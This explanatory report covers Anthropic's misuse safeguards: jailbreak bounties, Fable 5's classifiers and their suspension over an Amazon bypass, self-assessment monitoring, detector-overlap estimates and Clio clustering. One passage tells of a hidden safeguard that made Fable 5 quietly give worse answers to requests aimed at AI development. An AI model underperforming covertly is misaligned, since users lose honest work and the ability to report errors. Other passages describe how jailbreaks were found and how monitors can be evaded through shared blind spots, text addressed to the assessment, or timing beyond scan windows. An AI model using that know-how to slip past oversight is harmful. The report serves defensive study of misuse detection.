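No participant in the bounty for the final system found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore weak evidence about what a better-equipped attacker could do.

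### How a reported bypass reaches the training data

When somebody finds a jailbreak, Anthropic can generate similar synthetic ones and train a new classifier on them, much as in the *Rapid Response* experiments. Anthropic lists bounties, monitoring of past conversations and threat intelligence among its ongoing checks. In May 2025, it opened a bounty on classifiers it had not yet deployed, which let it find weaknesses before customers could exploit them.

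Monitoring requires stored conversations, and with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. The company said it needed the data to spot new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false alarms. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train new Claude models on it.

Customers disliked this, and in September Anthropic announced a system that keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the successor model, Fable 5.1, with no retention. Without stored records, Anthropic's staff cannot search those customers' past conversations for a jailbreak they learn about later.

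### Fable 5's safety margin

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and users were told when this happened.

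Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. The January paper's rate of 0.05% was for single queries rather than sessions, but a rate of up to 5% is still far higher, mainly because the new classifiers covered a much wider range of topics. At first, they blocked nearly all of biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, a day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch.

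The strictness also distorted tests of the model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond from 93.18% to 55.56%. Neither score is a satisfactory measure, because the higher one is for a model that the public can't use and the lower one measures the model and its safeguards together.

Another safeguard had Fable 5 give a subtly worse answer, without telling the user, if a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. The researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Anthropic made the safeguard visible within about a day. In a statement that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be more robust. This is a sound reason, since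 attackers can learn from each visible refusal which version of a request failed. But when the safeguard is hidden, honest users can't report false alarms, so those mistakes never reach the log.

### What testers found at the launch

Before the release, an outside partner of Anthropic tested Fable 5 with harmful requests about cyberattacks, both in plain wording and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic reports that the model complied with none of them. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a separate bounty program produced no universal jailbreak.

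The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got further by developing a new jailbreak. Its red-team leader, Xander Davies, wrote that within a few hours the team had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that after two more days, it sometimes also allowed several steps of malicious action with tools. Both findings can be right, because the partner measured resistance to known techniques, while AISI's experts kept working against this particular safeguard until an attack succeeded.

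### The suspension

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

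Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic and the press. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described only one narrow jailbreak, verbally. Some observers first suspected that AISI's work had prompted the order. SiliconANGLE also cited a Wall Street Journal report that a finding by Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed this. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one.

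Anthropic argued that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. The company called the behaviour routine defensive work inside the safety margin, a description that fits the search for vulnerabilities better than the exploit. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which includes exploit development under high-risk activities with legitimate uses. By that list, the classifiers probably missed something they were meant to catch, even if the practical harm was small.

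The larger disagreement was about how good a safeguard has to be. Suspending a model over one narrow bypass implies a standard close to complete protection. Anthropic answered that no provider can currently meet that standard, and that applying it to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier model releases. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and to detect the ones that succeed. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process with clear legal and technical rules.

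The red-teaming figures support Anthropic's technical point. The best system in the January paper let through one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, a million attempts by equally skilled people would produce about five successes, and Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it withdrew. The figures come from questions about weapons, not cybersecurity, where attack is harder to distinguish from defence. Whether the remaining risk was acceptable is as much a political question as a technical one, and it can't be settled from these figures alone.

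### Retraining before the return

Anthropic retrained before Fable 5 came back. It says it worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, and that the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

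The repair was announced 18 days after the order, which is consistent with Anthropic's earlier aim of strengthening its classifiers within days to weeks. Training alone must have taken less time, since the same period included the review of Amazon's evidence and talks with the government.

The 99% figure is for a known attack, and Anthropic gives no figure for other routes to the same behaviour. The repair also made the classifier flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, although the technique it blocked was, by Anthropic's account, hardly dangerous. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the safeguards were already strong when the same department ordered the suspension.

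### Deciding which bypasses are urgent

After the suspension, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start putting temporary measures in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

Anthropic also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could learn of it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 regardless of the other criteria.

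The same answer can therefore go from serious to trivial over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have scored high, but today the same jailbreak would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is accurate, the scale would probably put the finding at level 0 too. That rating would suit the company, which helped write the scale and ran the comparison with other models. Independent testers could repeat the comparison, and a government would need them to if it wanted an objective reason to act or not to act. The scale can also help a team that retrains classifiers decide which reports justify an urgent repair that causes extra false alarms, and which can wait for a more careful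 repair.

### Narrowing the safeguards again

Over the summer, Anthropic worked mainly on the opposite mistake, flagging harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with help from outside experts, setting out the harmless uses in detail. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Users could again ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

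This was a repair by data. The written rules made it easier because the team could add a whole class of harmless questions without first collecting thousands of complaints. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and sensitive research content, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the change reduced protection.

Fable 5.1 followed in September with 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes part of the reduction to a policy change. Users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, but they still may not use it to write exploits. In June, Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get help finding vulnerabilities.

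## Finding missed cases with a second assessment: Anthropic's self-assessment

The June bypass of Fable 5 became known because the people who found it worked for Amazon. An attacker would have kept it secret, and random checks would probably have missed the attacker, so a provider needs other ways to learn what its classifier let through.

People report some misses. A bank, for example, noticed that Sangfor's guard had allowed requests for help with gambling. Human auditors can also check conversations that nobody reports. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an early Anthropic policy statement, describes how staff review queued cases to check the company's automated systems and decide borderline cases. But auditors can check only the conversations they have time to read.

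A slower, stronger classifier can check far more conversations. Because it runs after the chatbot has answered, it can be larger than a guard that must decide in milliseconds. Any conversation it flags that the guard passed belongs in the log as a suspected miss. The chatbot has already answered by then, so the provider can only limit further harm, by closing the account or retraining the guard.

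### What to record

A log of misses needs to record more than the text, scores, threshold and model version, because people and programs will later judge the same conversation again. The table shows an invented example entry.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to the content | Conversation 7F3A, message 12, in encrypted storage | Lets an authorised reviewer fetch the text without copying it into the log |
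| First verdict | Passed, with a score of 0.31 and a threshold of 0.50 | Shows how far the classifier was from catching it |
| Versions | Classifier of 3 September, chatbot of 1 September | Lets the team test whether the current version still fails |
| Normalised text | Fingerprint of the text in standard spelling and spacing | Finds the same message in other disguises |
| Account and time | Account 5512, 9 September, 14:07 | Allows investigators to link related cases |
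| How it came to light | Second classifier | Helps to correct for what the log leaves out |
| Later verdicts | Harmful (second classifier, 9 September); harmful (reviewer 4, 11 September) | Separates a suspected miss from a confirmed one |

A missed case's score is a guide to which repair to try. If many misses score just under the threshold, lowering the threshold a little may be enough, whereas a miss at 0.02 calls for retraining.

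The team should store the original text as well as the normalised version, because normalisation removes the alteration the classifier needs to learn from. The fingerprint in the table is a hash, a short code calculated from a text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so the team can find copies of a message without opening any of them. Hashing doesn't find paraphrases. Also, someone who guesses a short message can check the guess against its hash, unless the calculation includes a secret key.

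The log should list each new verdict alongside the old ones, with the name of the person or program that gave it. If the log records only "harmful", nobody can later tell whether an expert read the conversation or a second classifier flagged it. Retraining on the second classifier's labels is close to self-training, which worked for Piet and colleagues only under favourable conditions.

### How self-assessment works

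Anthropic has run a second check of this kind since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how it works. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. The assessment ends with one sentence explaining the judgement.

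The record of refusals shows which of the real-time classifiers' misses are more urgent. If the classifiers passed a harmful request and Claude answered it, the user may have got something dangerous. If Claude refused, the mistake is less urgent but still worth training on.

The same model holds the conversation and assesses it, which saves computation. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed in a KV cache. After a conversation of 20,000 tokens, Claude therefore has to process only the added instruction and write a few tokens in reply, while a separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues also expect the assessments to improve with each new model, with no separate classifier to upgrade.

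The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, reports that each check adds ten tokens and that the checks increase total computation by less than 2%. Ten tokens are too few for a sentence of explanation, so that figure probably describes the usual case, in which Claude finds nothing wrong. The newspaper compares the increase in computation with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which is roughly the figure for the first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic estimates that their latest successor adds only about 1%. Self-assessment therefore adds little computation, but probably no less than the best real-time check. Its advantage is that it can flag any breach of Anthropic's usage policy, whereas the successor was built for questions about weapons.

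Users do not see the assessments, according to the Indian magazine Business Today, and a flag does not block anything. Like Fable 5's hidden safeguard in June, this gives attackers less to learn from but also prevents honest users from reporting false alarms. Attackers can still learn something if Anthropic closes their accounts, but only slowly and without knowing which message led to the closure.

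### What it has found

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Prothom Alo gives an example from August, when the system found more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse, all linked to one customer. Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

Zhang and colleagues also say that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Before training on a case like the one in August, a team would need to remove near-duplicates, since a hundred thousand incidents from one customer may be very similar.

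Prothom Alo describes an experiment in which researchers removed all examples of certain frauds and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of them. This tests detection of unseen kinds of harm, which many of the studies above do not. It is weaker evidence about unseen disguises, because a model that can recognise fraud may still miss it when it is written in a private code.

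The system also has a weakness that a separate classifier would partly avoid. Claude still sees everything the attacker wrote when it assesses a conversation, so a story that persuaded it that it was helping with an authorised security test may persuade it again. An attacker could also add text addressed to the assessment itself, much as Peng and colleagues did to get past Llama Guard 2. Judging a request is a different task from helping with it, so Claude may well recognise harm in something it has just answered. But the two judgements are likely to fail together more often than those of unrelated systems. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the system can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade it.

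### What the 78% measures

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A prompted classifier is a general language model given written instructions for judging text. These figures measure agreement between the two programs, so self-assessment could catch a higher or lower share of the conversations that are actually harmful.

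Suppose 1,250 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 1,000 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment flags 780 of those 1,000, which gives the published figure of 78% regardless of what it does with the other 250. If it misses all 250, it catches 62% of the harmful conversations, and if it flags them all, it catches 82%.

The false-alarm rate has a similar problem if the stronger classifier also labeled which conversations were harmless. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment flagged would then count as a false alarm, even though catching such cases is what makes a second check worthwhile.

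The 94% is encouraging because the worst cases matter most, but high-priority cases may also be the most obvious. Both systems may give a well-disguised dangerous request a low priority, or not flag it at all.

To estimate how accurate the two systems are, and not just how often they agree, experts would read a random sample of the conversations that both flagged, samples of those that only one flagged, and as many as they could of those that neither flagged. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic advises validating AI graders against human experts in safety tests and publishing the statistical uncertainty. Outsiders cannot do this for Anthropic. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post arguing that strong general models notice subtle misuse better than specialised guards do, points out that independent researchers have no access to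 the leading companies' monitoring systems.

### Estimating what both detectors missed

Comparing the results of two detectors that read the same traffic can also give an estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch is roughly the share of the population they caught the first time.

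Suppose people check every flag from two detectors. Detector A found 900 true violations and detector B found 780, and both detectors found 720 of the same violations.

| | B found | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| A found | 720 | 180 |
| A missed | 60 | ? |

B found 720 of A's 900, or 80%. If B is just as good at finding the violations that A missed, its 780 are 80% of the total $N$. In general, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ violations found by each detector and $m$ found by both,

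$$N \approx \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{900 \times 780}{720} = 975$$

Together the detectors found 900 + 780 − 720 = 960 cases, so about 15 escaped both. The margin of error on that estimate from chance alone is about 9.

People have to confirm the flags before the team calculates the estimate. If each detector had also raised 100 false alarms, with none in common, and the team had counted them as violations, the estimate would be 1,000 × 880 / 720, or about 1,222, which includes nearly 250 violations that do not exist.

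The more serious error comes from assuming that B does as well on the violations A misses as on the ones A catches. If attackers find a perturbation that always fools both detectors and use it for 200 more violations, A still finds 900, B finds 780, and 720 are common to both, so the estimate stays at 975. The true total is now 1,175, and 215 violations have escaped both detectors instead of 15.

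The estimate hardly moves even if the detectors occasionally catch the new perturbation. Say there are 100 such violations and each detector independently catches 10% of them. A finds 10 more, B finds 10 more, and one of these is common to both:

$$\frac{910 \times 790}{721} \approx 997$$

The detectors have now found 979 violations, so the team estimates that 18 escaped, when 96 actually did. Whenever the same cases are hard for both detectors, the detectors agree more than chance would predict, and the team wrongly takes this agreement as a sign that they missed few violations. If each detector specialises in what the other misses, the estimate is too high instead.

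Anthropic's detectors probably share some blind spots, because its real-time classifiers are prompted or fine-tuned Claude models and self-assessment also uses Claude. Retraining the real-time classifier on cases that the second check found improves it but also makes it more like the second check, so each new estimate will be less reliable than the last. A team that wants to keep using the method should reserve one detector whose findings never enter the other's training data. A detector that works from something other than the text, such as payment records or the timing of requests, would be better still.

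Even with these problems, the estimate is useful as a lower limit. If two detectors have overlapping weaknesses and an estimated 15 violations escaped both, the true number is probably at least 15.

### What never reaches the log

A misclassification log contains only the mistakes that a person or program detected, so it gives a distorted picture of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier misses 100 requests with altered spellings and 100 in private codes. A second classifier recognises 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second, so 90% of the logged misses involve spelling. After the team retrains the first classifier on the logged misses, it misses only 5 altered spellings but still misses all 100 requests in private codes. Its total misses fall from 200 to 105, a drop of just under half, while the log shrinks from 100 entries to about 15, a drop of 85%.

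A drop in logged misses is poor evidence that a classifier has improved. The number can also fall because the second check has become worse, or because attackers have switched to evasions that neither system recognises.

In 2026 Anthropic missed a case when it searched a different kind of log for incidents in which Claude had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had selected those transcripts with an automated search, which overlooked some others that also involved internet access. Staff found these in August only because they were assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The overlooked transcripts contained a fourth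 incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The new search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This offers limited reassurance, because a search that caught half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16, and the team knew what the four looked like when it designed the search.

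Software engineers in the 1970s used a more deliberate version of this test, planting known faults in a program and counting how many the testers found. A moderation team can likewise add confirmed evasions to the content its second classifier reads. If the classifier flags 40 out of 50, it catches about 80% of evasions like those, give or take 11 percentage points. But the planted examples come from the team's own collection, so the test does not cover evasions that nobody has thought of.

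Sometimes traffic passes through no detector at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such case, which the company admitted in its August risk report. The chats took place between May 2025 and April 2026. A log of the biological classifiers' mistakes would have no entries for them, so a later reader could mistake the gap for eleven months without a problem. A log should therefore also record how much traffic each detector examined.

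### Who reads the flags

A second check that flags 1% of harmless conversations creates a lot of work for reviewers. The hypothetical service has 10 million messages a day, 1,000 of which are violations. If each message is a separate conversation and the check catches 78% of the violations, reviewers would receive 780 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones each day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 3,360 hours, or the full working day of 420 people.

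With a priority score, four or five reviewers can handle the work by reading only the 1,000 most urgent flags. How much they find depends entirely on how well the score ranks the conversations. The team will not discover ranking mistakes unless reviewers also read a small random sample of the low-priority flags.

A model can review transcripts instead of people, as one did in Anthropic's search for incidents. People would have needed about 150 working years to review the 9.2 million transcripts at two minutes each. But the model's review is also an automated judgment, and the log should label it that way.

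Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's system for business customers, keeps conversation records in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic announced it in September and released a public test version on 23 November. When the system's automated monitoring finds signs of misuse across several requests, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. This includes the harm category, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). The customer's security staff investigate and report back to Anthropic.

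Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that those customers now have to find staff to handle the queue of alerts. They may also be better than Anthropic's reviewers at judging the cases. For example, a bank knows whether it hired someone to test its defences, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess. But the bank sees only its own cases, and some attacks are recognisable only alongside similar ones elsewhere.

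### The cost to privacy

Anthropic stores conversations with its strongest models for 30 days, partly to catch misuse that looks normal one request at a time, such as the use of a stolen password. Help Net Security notes that the company has not argued for 30 days in particular. A longer period would help with attacks discovered late. If somebody reports a new jailbreak 40 days after its first use, Anthropic will already have deleted the earliest conversations.

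Anthropic expected customers to dislike the policy. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a company report that called it a real risk to the business. Firms with confidential data had to rework contracts and notify their own clients before they could use the models, and many did not. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent testers also withheld their private questions from Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored them.

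Self-assessment does not require Anthropic to collect more data, but the company may keep flagged conversations for investigation. If false alarms were random and occurred in 1% of harmless conversations, a user with 100 such conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. In practice, security specialists, doctors and crime novelists would probably get far more than their share of false alarms, and their conversations may be among the most sensitive.

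Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reduces the exposure by separating the log from the content. A Safety Case contains only references to prompts and responses, not their text. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the encrypted records behind it may include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, in a format that even the customer's staff cannot read directly. To read a conversation, they presumably need their company's own copy. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored records, and Anthropic's employees receive an alert but cannot access the text.

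This protection makes it harder to use logged mistakes for retraining. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not use the stored data to train models or classifiers. If an attacker finds a new evasion at one of these firms and the monitoring catches it, Anthropic learns the harm category and whatever the security team chooses to tell it. Anthropic could write synthetic examples from a good description, as it does from its written rules, but without seeing the text that fooled the classifier.

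Exame reports that the monitoring covers requests through Anthropic's main programming interface but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of the company's hosted agents. Metz writes that OpenAI is testing a stricter form of privacy that would hide conversations from the company even while its models process them. Any second assessment would then have to run inside the same sealed system, and reviewers at OpenAI could check its verdicts against the text only if the customer shared the conversation with them.

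## Finding campaigns by grouping related cases

A second assessment like Anthropic's finds the classifier's misses one conversation at a time. A team has to compare log entries to learn whether similar misses come from many unrelated people or from one person with many accounts. The difference matters because closing accounts may stop one person but will do little to stop many unrelated people.

### A small invented log

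The log below comes from an imaginary marketplace whose classifier blocks any message that scores 0.50 or more. All the messages arrived on the same day.

| Entry | Time | Account | Message | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | A, opened that day | Advert for counterfeit pills | 0.91 | Blocked |
| 2 | 14:03 | A | Same advert, one word respelled | 0.64 | Blocked |
| 3 | 14:05 | A | Same advert, two words respelled | 0.38 | Passed |
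| 4 | 14:21 | B, opened that day | Exact copy of entry 3 | 0.38 | Passed |
| 5 | 14:22 | C, opened that day | Exact copy of entry 3 | 0.38 | Passed |
| 6 | 14:24 | D, opened that day | Same offer in new words, same contact address | 0.22 | Passed |
| 7 | 14:40 | E, four years old | Warning to buyers that quotes the advert | 0.71 | Blocked |
| 8 | 15:10 | F, two years old | Joke that uses one of the respelled words | 0.41 | Passed |
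| 9 | 19:45 | G, three years old | Threat to another seller, with a typing error | 0.35 | Passed |

A log of only mistakes would leave out entries 1 and 2, because the classifier was right to block them. But these entries show account A changing the advert until it passed. So a team also needs to keep recent blocked messages, at least long enough to compare them with what the same account sends next.

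Normalising the spelling gives entries 1 to 5 the same text, and so the same fingerprint. For messages that differ by a few words, a program can compare their three-word sequences. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences in two messages, a common measure of similarity is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two messages have 20 sequences each and share 16 of them, their score is 16/24, or 0.67. Since 10,000 entries make about 50 million pairs, grouping identical fingerprints first reduces the number of comparisons.

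Entry 6 shares few words with the other adverts. Embeddings would probably place it near them because it means the same thing, but they might also place the warning and the joke nearby, since both are about the same pills. Grouping by meaning finds rewritten copies, but it can also include people who are only discussing the subject.

Account details help to separate them. Accounts A to D were all opened that day, and D gives the same contact address as the other three, while E and F are years old. The analyst then looks for an innocent explanation. A seller might have asked friends to repost an advert. That would explain the copies, but probably not why every friend opened an account that day. The analyst can reasonably treat A to D as one campaign. The threat in entry 9 is a separate miss, and the blocked warning is a false alarm.

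### Retries after a block

People also reword harmless messages after a classifier wrongly blocks them. Account A's retries look bad because the message advertises counterfeit pills. The hypothetical service with 10 million messages a day blocks 990 violating messages and 9,999 harmless ones. If half the senders in each group reword and retry, the log gains about 500 retries from violators and 5,000 from innocent people. A retry is a good reason to read both versions, but not to punish the sender.

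Retries are also useful for retraining, because they show which changes lowered the score. Respelling the first word lowered the advert's score from 0.91 to 0.64, and respelling another lowered it to 0.38. The team can add all three versions to the training data with the same label.

Programs can retry much faster than people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, linked in the report to Russia, that used AI agents to test its malware against security products. If the malware was detected, the agents rebuilt it and tested it again until it went undetected. An attacker who did this to a moderation classifier could send each version from a different account. No single account would then show the retries, so the team would have to recognise the sequence from the texts.

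### Deciding what counts as a burst

Four new accounts posting pill adverts within an hour may be unusual, or it may be an ordinary afternoon. If accounts post such adverts independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, the chance that at least $k$ do so in a given hour is

$$P(N\geq k)=1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}$$

Suppose the usual rate is one account every two hours, so $\lambda=0.5$. The chance of four or more in an hour is then about 0.0018, or one in 570. The calculation uses accounts rather than messages because A's three attempts are not independent.

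A one-in-570 burst is weaker evidence of a campaign if the team watches 10,000 kinds of message with the same usual rate, because chance alone would produce about 18 such bursts an hour. The assumption of independence also fails whenever many people react to the same event. The team can use a burst to decide where to look, but it needs other evidence before calling the burst a campaign.

### How Clio groups conversations

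Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic groups conversations with Claude on a large scale. A model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what the user asked for. Clio turns the summaries into embeddings and sorts them with k-means, a standard method that looks for the grouping that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert e_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of summary $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the average of the cluster it belongs to. A model then reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and description. Clio arranges the thousands of clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can browse them without knowing in advance what to look for.

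K-means puts every conversation in a cluster, even if it fits none of the clusters well. Tamkin and colleagues warn that k-means may group rare topics badly. Clio matched 94% of 19,476 invented conversations to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to categorize, since people change the subject and make jokes.

The method is cheap. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. At that price per conversation, the hypothetical service could process a day's 10 million messages for about $4,900 if each message were a separate conversation.

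Clio takes four steps to protect privacy:

- The model leaves private information out of each conversation summary.
- Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum.
- The model leaves private information out of the cluster descriptions too.
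- A model checks the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no clusters with private information. They acknowledge that the steps could still fail together and that a summary can reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it.

Anthropic drops two of these protections, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, when it uses Clio to look for misuse. A minimum size would hide any campaign run from a handful of accounts. Authorised staff can also trace the results of these searches to individual accounts. To protect privacy, Anthropic relies mainly on limiting who can see the results.

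### The coordinated abuse Clio found

Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them.

Many accounts in another cluster used the same complicated prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for one violation of that kind, but says it removed these because they were coordinating. Clio also flagged heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

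Some of these groups varied their text enough to evade a search for matching strings, but Clio still clustered their conversations by meaning. Tamkin and colleagues treat the clusters as leads for further investigation, and in each case Anthropic staff read the conversations before acting.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse. After launching Claude's ability to operate a computer in October 2024, it checked conversations that used this ability. It also checked conversations about politics before the US elections that year. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

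### Comparing clusters with the classifier's verdicts

Clustering can also reveal kinds of mistakes that are hard to recognise from single cases. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate each conversation in a random sample from 1 (least concerning) to 5 (most concerning). For every cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. A cluster with a high average rating but few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing cases, and the reverse suggested false alarms.

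The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for extreme sexual and violent fiction, and 31% in a cluster about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Some conversations in each cluster may have been acceptable, so these figures do not show how many violations the classifiers missed.

The false alarms included job applications, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that CVs were flagged because, like conversations about tracking people, they contain a lot of personal information. A team could respond by adding harmless CVs to the training data.

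Across clusters, the ratings and the flag rates had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct, so this comparison, like the one for self-assessment, can't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifier share. Averages also hide rare failures. If the classifier misses one dangerous request in a cluster of 1,000 otherwise harmless conversations, neither the cluster's average rating nor its flag rate changes noticeably.

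### Misuse spread over many requests

Clio excluded customers whose agreements prevented Anthropic from keeping their conversations. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards extends cross-request monitoring to these customers, who keep the records themselves.

Anthropic cited an operation from its September threat report as an example of misuse spread over many sessions. The operation targeted roughly 50 organisations, and Anthropic attributes it to Chinese-speaking operators, including two university students. A lead AI agent divided the work among many other agents running at the same time. The operators saved target lists and stolen passwords between sessions, so each new session could continue where an earlier one had stopped. They extracted student records from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency.

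Reviewing one agent's task alone might show only a request to examine a server, which security staff also do. Reviewing the sessions together would show the same targets and passwords recurring. The report does not explain how Anthropic detected the operation, so the case is better evidence of the need for such monitoring than of how well the new system works. Moreover, the operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, whereas Anthropic developed the safeguards for business customers of its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

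The new system may be better suited to stolen keys, the codes that customers' software uses to access Claude. Anthropic's threat report describes attackers who used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another attacker rotated several stolen keys and mixed his requests with the owners' requests. Linking accounts by behaviour could cause serious errors here, because the accounts belong to the victims. The customer's staff are well placed to notice that nobody at the company sent the requests.

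According to Metz, the monitoring software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a rolling window of traffic, but Help Net Security notes that the company hasn't disclosed the window's length. An attacker might never have two steps in the same window if they wait long enough between them.

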